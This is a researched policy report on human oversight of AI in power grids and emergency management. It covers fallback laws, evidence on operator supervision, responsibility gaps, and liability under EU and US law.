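### What state laws require

As introduced, Montana's Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act, would have required deployers whose AI controls critical infrastructure to have a way to revert to human control. The version that became law in 2025 requires a risk management policy instead.

One argument for the change is that a fixed duty to return to human control makes little sense for frequency control, where a person could not take over in time and a conventional relay would be a better fallback. A policy lets a company choose the right fallback for each system. But a company can satisfy a duty to have a policy without showing that the fallback works. The original bill's requirement would have been easier to test, because an inspector could have asked the company to switch off the AI and hand over to its staff.

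Neither version covers all three conditions. A way to revert to human control gives a person authority and some technical means to intervene, but the grid could already be beyond recovery by the time they take over. In the reserve example, the company would have complied with such a duty and still been 600 megawatts short.

California's Senate Bill 833, proposed in 2025, went further than Montana's original bill. It would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and approve proposed actions before they took effect. It did not become law that year. Prior approval would suit an AI that recommends maintenance schedules or reservoir releases several hours ahead. A strict approval rule would effectively ban a learned load-shedding controller, because nobody could approve its actions in time. A legislature might reasonably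 want that ban while there is so little evidence for such controllers, but an explicit ban would be clearer.

California did enact a different AI law in 2025, Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require a grid company that uses such a model to keep an override or a fallback.

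A more useful rule would require deployers to demonstrate the whole handover under difficult conditions. For example, staff could switch off the forecaster that sets the reserve, without warning, on a simulated cold evening and record how long it takes to restore 1,500 megawatts of reserve. If that takes four hours, the company has to keep extra power stations ready or stop relying on the forecaster four hours before it might need that reserve.

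## Whether people can exercise control in practice

Switching off an AI forecaster on a simulated cold evening tests whether staff can restore the reserve after someone decides to stop the AI, but not whether anyone would notice that it needed stopping. An operator with a stop button, an hour to act and a sound fallback still lacks effective control if the screen looks normal while problems develop on the grid.

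An organisation can grant formal authority in a job description, but that does not by itself give a person effective control, which is the ability to change the outcome for the better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for effective control: the relevant information reaches the person, the person notices it, they interpret it correctly, they are able to act (which takes skill and willingness as well as permission), and a suitable action is available at that moment. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

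Permission to intervene is only part of one condition for human control, but it is the part a rule can most easily require. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Human review can also make the outcome worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in one recommendation in 200, and a reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer stops four of the five wrong ones but also rejects about 50 right ones. The review is worthwhile only if an error does more than 12 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That is probably true of switching advice that could black out a town. It is less obvious for an AI that sends out rescue crews, because every needless rejection delays help to someone.

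### The hardest tasks with the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are badly placed to supervise automatic systems. She was writing about conventional automation in industrial plants and aircraft, not AI. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. People are left with the rest, including everything the designers failed to foresee. They therefore get the hardest tasks, with less practice because the machine has taken over the routine ones.

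Suppose 40 operators handle 200 overloads a year, or five each. The company then introduces an AI that resolves 95% of them, leaving the operators with the ten a year that it could not solve. Each operator now handles an overload about once every four years.

Operators' skills fade under these conditions. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She also noticed that newly automated plants relied on staff who had once run them by hand, an advantage later staff would not have. A trial with today's experienced operators may therefore overstate how well their successors will supervise the same AI.

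Operators can also lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of the system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. When operators take over from a program that has adjusted generators all morning, they have to work out which lines are close to their limits, which they would already know if they had made the adjustments themselves. Staying attentive is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Gaube and colleagues likewise consider people poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

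Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system has not told them to act. Even careful people can make either mistake. If a tool has been right 500 times in a row, checking the next answer looks like a waste of time. Gaube and colleagues also note that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

An alarm can tell the operator when to pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

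### The alarms that failed in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated it found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had stopped working at 14:14, before the blackout. The software was conventional, not AI. The operators did not know it had failed, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order.

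Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators had no alarms to confirm this and did not recognise how serious it was. Shortly before 16:06 another overloaded line disconnected, and the failure then spread too fast for anyone to stop it. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost.

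Unlike their Spanish colleagues in 2025, the operators therefore had an hour between the first of these line failures and the final cascade, the authority to shed load, and a last resort that would probably have worked. But they lacked an accurate picture of the grid. Their own company's computer staff had some of the missing information. They knew that a server had failed and restarted it, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator could not supply the missing information because its own analysis software was out of action for much of the afternoon.

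An AI that reports only problems has the same weakness, because its silence can mean that all is well or that it has stopped. Sending a harmless test alarm at regular intervals would show which is true. If FirstEnergy's operators had expected one every ten minutes, they could have known about the failure by 14:24, 41 minutes before the first of the three lines disconnected. The earlier warning might not have been enough on its own, since the task force also criticised the company's tree-trimming and its understanding of its own network. A test alarm also confirms only that messages get through, not that an AI's judgments are right.

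### Operators and AI in control rooms

Few researchers have studied how grid operators work with AI, and their samples are small. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a questionnaire answered by 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators said a more volatile power system requires more active balancing, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Earlier experience with too many tools and outdated systems had made them hesitant.

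These answers are useful because they come from people who do the job, but they concern attitudes to automation in general and do not show whether an operator would catch a wrong recommendation. Fifteen people are also too few for precise percentages. If 12 of them shared a worry, the true share among all such operators could be from about 52% to 96%, even if the 15 were a random sample.

The complaint about too many tools fits Koster's (2025) account, in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. New tools have given operators there more information, but it is scattered across many separate systems that they have to compare by hand. An AI assistant meant to solve this problem could make it worse if it adds another screen.

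Pacific Northwest National Laboratory went further and measured performance, but in a pilot study with only one participant. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) describe the study in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. The participant worked in a replica control room with a simulated grid of 118 nodes. After a training day, the participant dealt with each of seven threatened failures both with and without advice from a neural network called ACAT, an early prototype at level 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. The participant could ignore ACAT's advice and test any plan in a conventional simulator before carrying it out.

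The times below appear to be in seconds. The violation score adds up how far equipment was still outside its limits in the participant's final solution, so zero is best.

| Scenario | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Violation score without | Violation score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage, north | 591 | 0 (solved from memory) | 112.69 | 8.41 |
| Easy: high voltage, west | 462 | 103 | 0 | 0 |
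| Easy: overloads after a line loss | 417 | 630 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium: overload after a transformer loss | 468 | 918 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium: voltage collapse after a line loss | 605 | 721 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium: voltage collapse after a transformer loss | 289 | 148 | 45.63 | 78.99 |
| Hard: possible system-wide blackout | 560 | 746 | 0.88 | 0 |

Excluding the scenario solved from memory, the average time rose from 467 seconds without the tool to 544 with it. With one participant and a mixed order of trials, this difference could easily be chance, and a statistical test found no significant effect. The participant said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, partly because ACAT identified places by node number while operators know them by substation name. ACAT also recommended load shedding too often; the participant found a solution without it in all seven scenarios.

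The participant showed the opposite of automation bias, trusting ACAT less than the written procedures on every measure in five of the seven scenarios. Average scores were about 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for the tool and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. This distrust sometimes slowed the participant down. When the loss of a transformer overloaded some lines, ACAT helped the participant find a solution that disturbed the grid about half as much, but the participant spent almost twice as long on it and made extra checks.

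Operators may still be prone to automation bias. ACAT's advice was often visibly odd, which made it easy to doubt. A tool that is right 99% of the time and whose errors look normal would be a much harder test. Wenskovitch and colleagues did not include deliberately wrong recommendations.

One of the participant's mistakes shows how human intervention can undo a good plan. In the second voltage-collapse scenario, the participant worked out a complete solution in the simulator with ACAT available, but left out one step on the main console, confident that fewer actions would be enough. As a result, equipment stayed outside its limits. The participant still gave their own performance the highest possible rating in every scenario. An organisation may therefore learn little about operators' actual control by asking whether they feel in control.

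### AI4REALNET and its missing results

The European Union is funding a much larger effort, AI4REALNET, which develops AI for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. The project of about €4 million runs from October 2023 to March 2027. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on the EU's research database, CORDIS, covers the project's work up to September 2025. It lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for testing. Some tests disturb the AI with simulated failures and cyberattacks. Others have protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload while they use a shared interface.

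The account describes how the partners will measure these things but gives no results with operators. *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation by Bessa, gives April 2026 as the planned date for joining the software components at RTE, the French grid operator. As of early October 2026, the project does not appear to have published results on whether real operators catch an AI's errors or make better decisions with its help.

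The closest evidence concerns GridOptions, an AI-based tool already in TenneT's control room that suggests ways to prevent overloads in the next 24 hours. All of the tool's users took part in a 2025 user-experience evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues, listed among the project's publications on CORDIS, and the tool scored highly on almost every measure. This is encouraging because people are unlikely to use a tool they dislike, but liking a tool can also make them less critical.

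Measuring how often operators catch wrong recommendations, which is the missing evidence, would not require a huge sample. Suppose 15 operators each face 20 planted errors, spread among many correct recommendations in a training simulator. If they catch 80% of the 300 errors, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the same person's answers resemble each other and operators in an exercise expect trouble. Even so, the result would be much better evidence of effective control than a trust score.

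### Games, web forms and real disasters

Researchers have tested people and AI together in disaster scenarios more often than in control rooms, but mostly in artificial settings. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) used a game called AtomicOrchid. Online players act as commanders and guide outdoor players, who have to evacuate virtual targets from an area threatened by a fictional radioactive cloud (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014, *Explore social issues around planning support agent through mixed reality game*).

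Ramchurn and colleagues added a planning agent that could assign tasks to the field players. It chose assignments using a mathematical model in which the best task for one person depends on what the others do and how the situation may develop. Commanders could ask the agent for a plan. The researchers compared these trials with a version in which people made all the assignments.

With the agent, players completed more tasks and worked more efficiently, and commanders took on a more supervisory role. This is good evidence that people can share planning with an agent under time pressure. But Bainbridge worried about supervisory roles, and a game is too short to show whether commanders lose the ability to plan for themselves. Ramchurn and colleagues also discuss how unchecked freedom to request plans could lead to poor performance. Because this was a game, nobody was hurt if players accepted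 a bad plan.

A more recent study found an AI more accurate than people at classifying disaster information, which does not necessarily justify leaving people out. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (D'cruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned decision-maker with 61 people who had experience of disasters: 12 involved in rescue or relief operations, 19 victims and 30 volunteers. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts. In a web application, the participants classified old social-media posts, satellite images and drone images, for example by whether a building was damaged. The AI was right 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the rescue and relief group, 66% for the victims and 61% for the volunteers.

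The participants did not see the AI's advice, so the study compares people with AI and provides no evidence about people supervising AI. The comparison also favours the AI, which had learned from the same collections of images and posts, with the same labels, while the participants had a short tutorial. Some of those labels are debatable. D'cruz and colleagues merged the original categories so that minor damage counted as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. A participant who sensibly applied one standard to both would lose marks, but a model can learn the difference from the labels.

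The image model that supplied the AI's drone assessments found only 47% of the destroyed buildings. An official who knew only the AI's 88% average would have little reason to look for the rest.

In their review of the disaster literature, Domfeh and Dancy found few tests in real conditions. Several of the successes they report are gains in speed, such as an augmented-reality system that cut the time for search-and-rescue tasks by 15%. This could save lives, but it doesn't show whether users would notice a wrong instruction. The review also includes some purely conceptual proposals, although its selection rules called for empirical evidence. Domfeh and Dancy conclude that researchers do not yet fully understand how well an AI's explanations work for people under stress.

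The hurricane deployments by Manzini and colleagues come closer to what is needed, because people inspected every building damage assessment during a real response. But the inspectors had helped develop the system, and the number of errors they missed is unknown because there is no accuracy figure for those buildings.

### Alerts when the AI is unsure

If an AI's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong, people can concentrate on those cases. Domfeh and Dancy describe a test by Rastogi and colleagues, who gave participants more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with explanations, this made participants less inclined to stick to the AI's first answer and improved the accuracy of the joint decisions. Although these were user experiments rather than emergencies, they are the most direct evidence for any remedy considered here.

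The method depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose that in normal weather an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 recommendations and wrong in 1% of them, and unsure about the other 200 and wrong in 10%. Alerts on the unsure cases then cover 20 of its 28 errors, or 71%. In an unfamiliar storm, it might be confident about just as many recommendations but wrong in 8% of the confident cases and 20% of the unsure ones. The alerts would then cover only 40 of 104 errors, or 38%, and most of the errors would be in the recommendations that people spend the least time checking.

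AI4REALNET is developing a separate tool to predict when a grid-control agent will fail. This could help with overconfidence if the tool does not share the agent's blind spots. The warning also has to arrive early enough to decide on a remedy that will take effect in time. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* calls the deadline for that decision the "last time to decide".

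### Several options in place of one

GridOptions offers its users several possible actions, with evidence for and against each. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) write in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, because someone who has to choose between a cheap action and a safer one cannot simply press "accept". But their study is a design exercise based on two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud while working, and it did not compare operators who saw several options with operators who saw one.

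Giving the operator several options also does not protect against an error common to all of them. If the network record omits a line under repair, the AI may present five plans that are all unsafe, and their variety may make them look better tested than they are. Comparing options also takes time. Koster and colleagues' design for an unplanned outage limits the calculation to five minutes and has the operator narrow the problem so that the AI can produce a single usable plan.

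The evidence attached to each option may not help as much as designers hope. In Domfeh and Dancy's review, one study found that making an AI's reasoning more visible reduced over-reliance, while another found that explanations could mislead people as well as give them confidence. Gaube and colleagues also conclude that explanations do not guarantee that a person understands the system or intervenes reliably. For a grid, showing the result of an independent check beside each option might work better, because it gives the operator information the AI did not produce.

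### Drills without the AI

Bainbridge's argument implies that operators should regularly practice without the automation. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. None of the operator or disaster studies described here tested whether such practice preserves skill over several years, so the case for it rests mainly on her reasoning.

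The test at Pacific Northwest offers a little evidence on the effect of practice. The participant repeated three scenarios without ACAT, and the times fell by about 60% to 70%, from 591, 468 and 462 seconds to 194, 150 and 190. Some of this improvement must have come from remembering the answers, since the participant later solved one of the same scenarios with no working time. A company that repeats the same drill every year could therefore record excellent times from operators who would struggle with a new problem.

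Drills should vary the fault, and in some the AI should give wrong advice, because operators already know something is wrong if the AI is switched off. Bainbridge recognised that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general ways of diagnosing a problem rather than a list of responses. Real work may be better practice than any exercise. If operators resolved one overload in ten themselves and then compared their answer with the AI's, each of the 40 operators in the earlier example would handle one every two years, as well as the cases the AI cannot solve. They would still need two or three simulator sessions a year.

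### Limits on workload

The experiments by Rastogi and colleagues also give the clearest reason to limit how many decisions a person has to review. Participants rejected 48% of wrong predictions when they had ten seconds for each and 67% when they had twenty-five. If the same rates applied to 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, a reviewer would accept 26 errors at the faster pace and about 17 at the slower one. The slower review would take almost seven hours instead of just under three. Because a third of the errors would get through even at the slower pace, a workload limit cannot replace an automatic check of each action.

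There is less evidence about how performance changes over a long shift. D'cruz and colleagues suggest that fatigue explains why the relief worker who completed the most scenarios (18) was right only 59% of the time. But they attribute the victims' better scores to their having completed more scenarios than the other groups. Fatigue and practice may both affect performance, but one person's score is not enough to separate them. In the Pacific Northwest test, heart measurements suggested a higher mental load with ACAT in several scenarios, while the participant's own ratings hardly changed. Managers who rely on staff to report overload may therefore respond too late.

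A company that limits how many recommendations an operator reviews also needs a rule for handling the excess. If an operator can properly check 20 recommendations an hour and a storm produces 60, the company can bring in two more people, postpone the less urgent 40, or let the AI act alone within tighter automatic constraints. If it does none of these, the operator will still have formal authority over all 60 but will have one minute to check each instead of the three minutes needed.

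## Who answers for the outcome

An operator who has one minute to check each recommendation may approve one that cuts power to a hospital. Suppose two lines supply the hospital. A crew has taken one out of service for repairs, but a planner forgot to enter this in the network record. An AI recommends opening a switch on the other line to relieve an overload elsewhere, and the automatic check approves the action because it uses the same record. The operator accepts the recommendation after 50 seconds, and the hospital loses power. Its emergency generator fails to start, and a patient whose breathing machine stops suffers a lasting injury.

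The planner, the operator, the AI's developer and the hospital could each make a reasonable case that someone else was responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Five kinds of responsibility in one power cut

In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues separate causal, role, moral and legal responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Accountability to the public is a fifth kind, because a company can owe people an explanation even when it owes them no money.

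Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. A common test is whether the harm would have happened without the contribution. The patient would have been unharmed if the planner had updated the record, if the AI had recommended a different switch, if the operator had telephoned the crew, or if the generator had started. All four count as causes under this test, so causation alone does not determine who should answer for the harm.

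Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The planner had to keep the record current, the operator had to review the recommendation, the grid company had to give its operators enough time, and the hospital had to test its generator. An organisation can check whether these duties are being met before anything goes wrong.

Ryan and colleagues deliberately base moral responsibility on answerability, a milder idea than blame. A person is morally answerable if others can reasonably ask them to justify what they did, and whether they deserve blame depends on the answer. An operator who had twelve urgent recommendations waiting and a company target of one minute each has a good justification, but one who had an empty queue and never reads the recommendations does not. Safety investigators sometimes apply a substitution test, asking whether other people with the same training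 would have done the same. If 14 out of 15 operators accept the same recommendation in a simulator, blaming the one who was on shift will not prevent another power cut.

Legal liability means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. The law can make a company pay even when nobody is to blame. It can also protect an agency from liability even when its staff are to blame.

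In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens described public accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. For a grid company, the forum might be a regulator or a legislature. A company that confidentially settles an injured person's claim has met its legal liability but has explained nothing to the public.

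The AI can have only causal responsibility in this case. It had a task and performed it badly, but it cannot justify itself, pay damages or resign.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
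2. A learning machine follows rules that come from its training and experience, not from its developer.
3. The developer therefore cannot predict everything it will do.
4. The operator did not write the rules either, and is no better able to predict the machine's behaviour.
5. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible.
6. For some of the harm it causes, therefore, nobody is responsible.

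Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The premise about control is the weakest. People can be responsible for a kind of harm they foresaw, even if they could not predict the particular event. In the worked safety case for switching advice, the grid company allowed one unsafe recommendation in 1,000 and expected 20 recommendations a day. It could therefore expect about seven unsafe recommendations a year, though it could not know which ones they would be. A company that goes ahead with this knowledge can reasonably be asked what it did to catch them. Matthias could reply that some errors are of a kind nobody foresaw. That may be true, but a missing entry in a network record is a kind of error that people did foresee.

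Another objection is that unpredictability need not remove responsibility. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people make when they develop and use the technology. If a company assigns someone the duty to monitor the AI and withdraw it when its errors increase, that person is answerable for that duty even when a particular error was unpredictable. This objection holds only if the person has the means to carry out the duty. Otherwise, the assignment closes the gap only formally, and the person takes the blame for a system they could not control.

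Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) accept that there may be responsibility gaps but argue that these can be good, because they spare individuals unfair blame and the burden of hard decisions. Ryan and colleagues disagree and want to reduce the gaps, so that people do not face unfair blame and organisations can learn from mistakes. Their view seems right for infrastructure, because if nobody has to explain the hospital's power cut, people may never find out that the record was wrong.

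The law can require payment without fault, so a gap in moral responsibility does not prevent compensation. But the injured patient's family may want more than money. The philosopher John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but there is no suitable person to punish. In such cases, the public may settle on whoever last operated the controls.

### Operators who absorb the blame

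In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Her main examples involve conventional automation, not AI. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open. An indicator showed only whether the valve had received the command to close, and the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and its autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and lost control. All 228 people on board died. In both cases people made real mistakes, but designers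 and managers had created the conditions for them.

Elish interprets a few well-known accidents, so her work does not establish how often operators take an unfair share of the blame, but it does help a company recognise the danger beforehand. The operator in the hospital case had formal authority but too little time and no independent information, and the log recorded their approval. A procedure that requires "operator approval for every action" can therefore make a system look well supervised when its main effect is to determine whom the company will blame.

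Ryan and colleagues use a related term from medicine, "liability sink", for a person who absorbs legal or moral responsibility for an AI output that they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct.

### York's method for assigning safety tasks

Ryan and colleagues propose drawing these responsibilities as a diagram that engineers can include in a safety case. Each statement in the diagram identifies an actor (a person, an institution or an AI), an occurrence (a decision, an action or an omission) and the sense in which the actor is responsible for it. The diagram also includes resources, such as a database or a warning, and links that show who uses them and who works under whom.

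Engineers first diagram the tasks as planned, then go through each task and resource with guide words borrowed from hazard analysis, such as "late", "insufficient" or "incorrect", and work out what would happen in each case. A person or institution that performs a task badly may become morally answerable or legally liable for the outcome, while an AI can only be a cause of it.

The York researchers first applied the method to a past accident. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost the record of her path each time, so it could not predict a collision in time. It had limited ability to brake and relied on a safety driver, who was distracted and intervened too late.

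The analysis found that Uber had assessed risk inadequately and had not properly monitored whether its drivers were paying attention, and that the federal regulator had left safety assessments voluntary. These failures placed more of the risk on the driver, who had the last chance to avoid the crash but intervened late. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court. Ryan and colleagues consider the settlement a missed opportunity to test who is liable for such accidents.

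The driver bore some of the responsibility, because watching the road was her job. But a diagram that included only her failure would suggest hiring a better driver and leave out two other remedies that the full diagram suggests, monitoring drivers and fixing the software. Pouresmaeil and colleagues, who list the crash among AI incidents, also note that the fault in some such cases may lie with algorithms or data that developers chose.

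The method could not trace decisions inside Uber, because the accident report named no individuals there. This is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. Outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for the result of an organisation's decisions because so many people contribute to them.

The second case concerns an AI under development that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. Its training data had about 20 records from less deprived patients for every one from a more deprived patient. About 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the less deprived group. The AI could therefore be less accurate for people in deprived areas.

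The researchers found nobody responsible for this flaw. Clinic staff had kept the records to treat patients, not to train an AI, and one missed entry made almost no difference to the data as a whole. The researchers therefore added the task of compensating for the bias and assigned it to the developer, who has the skills to fill in missing values statistically. The clinician could still have to answer for a wrong prediction, but would know when to doubt the tool.

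Applied to the hospital, the same procedure might produce this:

| Task | Who has it | Possible failure | Change before the AI goes into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record lines under repair | Outage planner | Entry missing or late | The crew may not start work until the planner confirms the entry |
| Check that the record is current | Nobody | No one does it | The grid company assigns daily checks to a named engineer |
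| Review each recommendation | Operator | Too little time | The shift manager limits the number per hour |
| Identify switching that affects a hospital | Developer of the automatic check | Check has no list of hospitals | The developer adds the list and requires a telephone call |
| Test the emergency generator | Hospital | Tests too rare | The hospital tests under full load and reports failures |

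The second row is the most valuable, because an accident inquiry would have found the missing duty only after the injury. But there is little evidence yet that the method prevents accidents. The Tempe analysis relied on published findings about a known crash, and the failures in the diabetes case are hypothetical. Ryan and colleagues report positive early feedback from experts but say the method still needs a formal study with safety practitioners or a trial on a real safety case. They also lack criteria for deciding when someone who contributed to an outcome should have to justify it.

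### New York asks utilities what AI they use

Utility regulators can hold a grid company to account only if they know where it uses AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's had opened a formal examination, asking utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

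New York's Public Service Commission followed on 17 September 2026 with an order that requires electric, gas and water utilities to report on their AI within 60 days, by 16 November. After that, they will have to report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls the move an audit, but it has no findings yet.

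Each utility has to list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted governance frameworks and use the information to decide what rules it needs. Its definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes load forecasters as well as controllers. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the commission's concerns, including invented outputs, bias, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". These are reasons for the inquiry, not faults the commission has found in New York.

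The utilities' replies so far are brief. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to improve customer service, identify potential equipment problems early, and strengthen inspection and mapping. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory and that it has policies and controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. Neither reply addresses who would answer for a wrong recommendation.

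Connecticut may go further on that point. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's utility regulator for details of each AI system, including its vendors and level of human oversight. Tong said the utilities certainly use AI already, but the extent is not public.

An inventory is a sensible start, but a utility could complete it without identifying anyone accountable. Regulators would learn more if each entry also named the person who can withdraw the system and stated how many recommendations operators had accepted, rejected and later found to be wrong. If operators rejected none of 5,000 recommendations, the AI might be excellent or nobody might be checking it, and the regulator would know to ask which.

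### The evacuation alert across Los Angeles County

An agency and its vendor may disagree about who is responsible even when everyone knows which system failed. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles fires, the county's emergency managers issued an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, but it went to phones across the county, home to almost 10 million people. The system used conventional software, not AI.

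County officials said their staff had selected the correct area and attributed the error to software from the vendor, Genasys. Robert Garcia, a local member of Congress, investigated and published his findings in May 2025. Genasys told him that the county had saved the correct area, but the location data did not reach the federal alert system, probably because of a network disruption. The Genasys software did not warn the county that the area was missing. The message also did not name the place at risk, so people 50 kilometres away could not tell that it was not meant for them.

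The county's and the vendor's explanations are compatible. A network fault may have started the error, while a missing check in the software let it through and vague wording made it worse. The vendor, Genasys, was in the best position to add the check. The county could have insisted on it in the contract, and could also have required every message to name a place. Genasys added safeguards afterwards.

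Residents could question county officials and vote against the elected leaders above them, but they had no similar way to hold the company accountable. The county had to answer for software it had not written and could not easily inspect.

AI would make such a dispute harder to settle. In Los Angeles, investigators could check whether an area was missing from the data. If a learned model chose the wrong evacuation area, investigators might find no missing data or undelivered messages, and the vendor could argue that the county's fire data had been unusual.

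### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to make clear that software, including AI and software supplied as an online service, is a product. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

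Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so one wrong recommendation is not automatically a defect. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after release. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if proof would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claim is likely to be right.

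The patient in the hospital case could sue the developer of the switching tool under these rules. The hospital could not use them to recover its lost income, because they cover only injuries to people and certain damage to private property and data. The grid company could itself count as the manufacturer if it had substantially modified the AI outside the developer's control. Courts will have to settle whether monthly retraining amounts to a substantial modification.

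The directive does not cover the planner's missing entry or the company's one-minute target, because neither is a product defect. The patient would have to rely on national negligence law for those. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Electricity also counts as a product. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable for damage to household appliances caused by excessive voltage, without requiring proof of fault. An AI that raised the voltage too far could lead to the same kind of claim. This reasoning is harder to apply to a power cut, because no defective electricity reaches the customer.

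### Lawsuits and immunity in the United States

American law has no equivalent nationwide rule for software. Mondaq lists three possible claims if AI causes a power station to fail: product liability against the vendor, negligence against the power company for poor oversight or testing, and strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. Negligence seems the most promising in the hospital case, because it covers the whole arrangement, including the record and the workload. Strict liability is unlikely to succeed, since courts usually reserve it for activities such as blasting. Mondaq adds that standard insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI.

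Even a patient with strong evidence of negligence might be unable to sue the utility. During New York City's 1977 blackout, Julius Strauss fell on the unlit basement stairs of his apartment building. A jury in another case had already found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent in the blackout. But New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that the company owed Strauss no duty for the building's common areas, because his landlord, not Strauss, was its customer there. The court wanted to limit the company's liability to a manageable level. A hospital patient could face the same obstacle, since the hospital is the utility's customer.

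Other limits come from tariffs, the official terms on which utilities supply electricity. Tariffs often exclude liability for ordinary negligence. Several regional grid operators have similar federally approved terms.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is immune from many claims for damages. In June 2023, the state's Supreme Court ruled five to four that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which prevents people from suing a state without its consent. ERCOT is a private non-profit, but the majority considered it an arm of the state because the legislature had given the Public Utility Commission of Texas complete authority over it.

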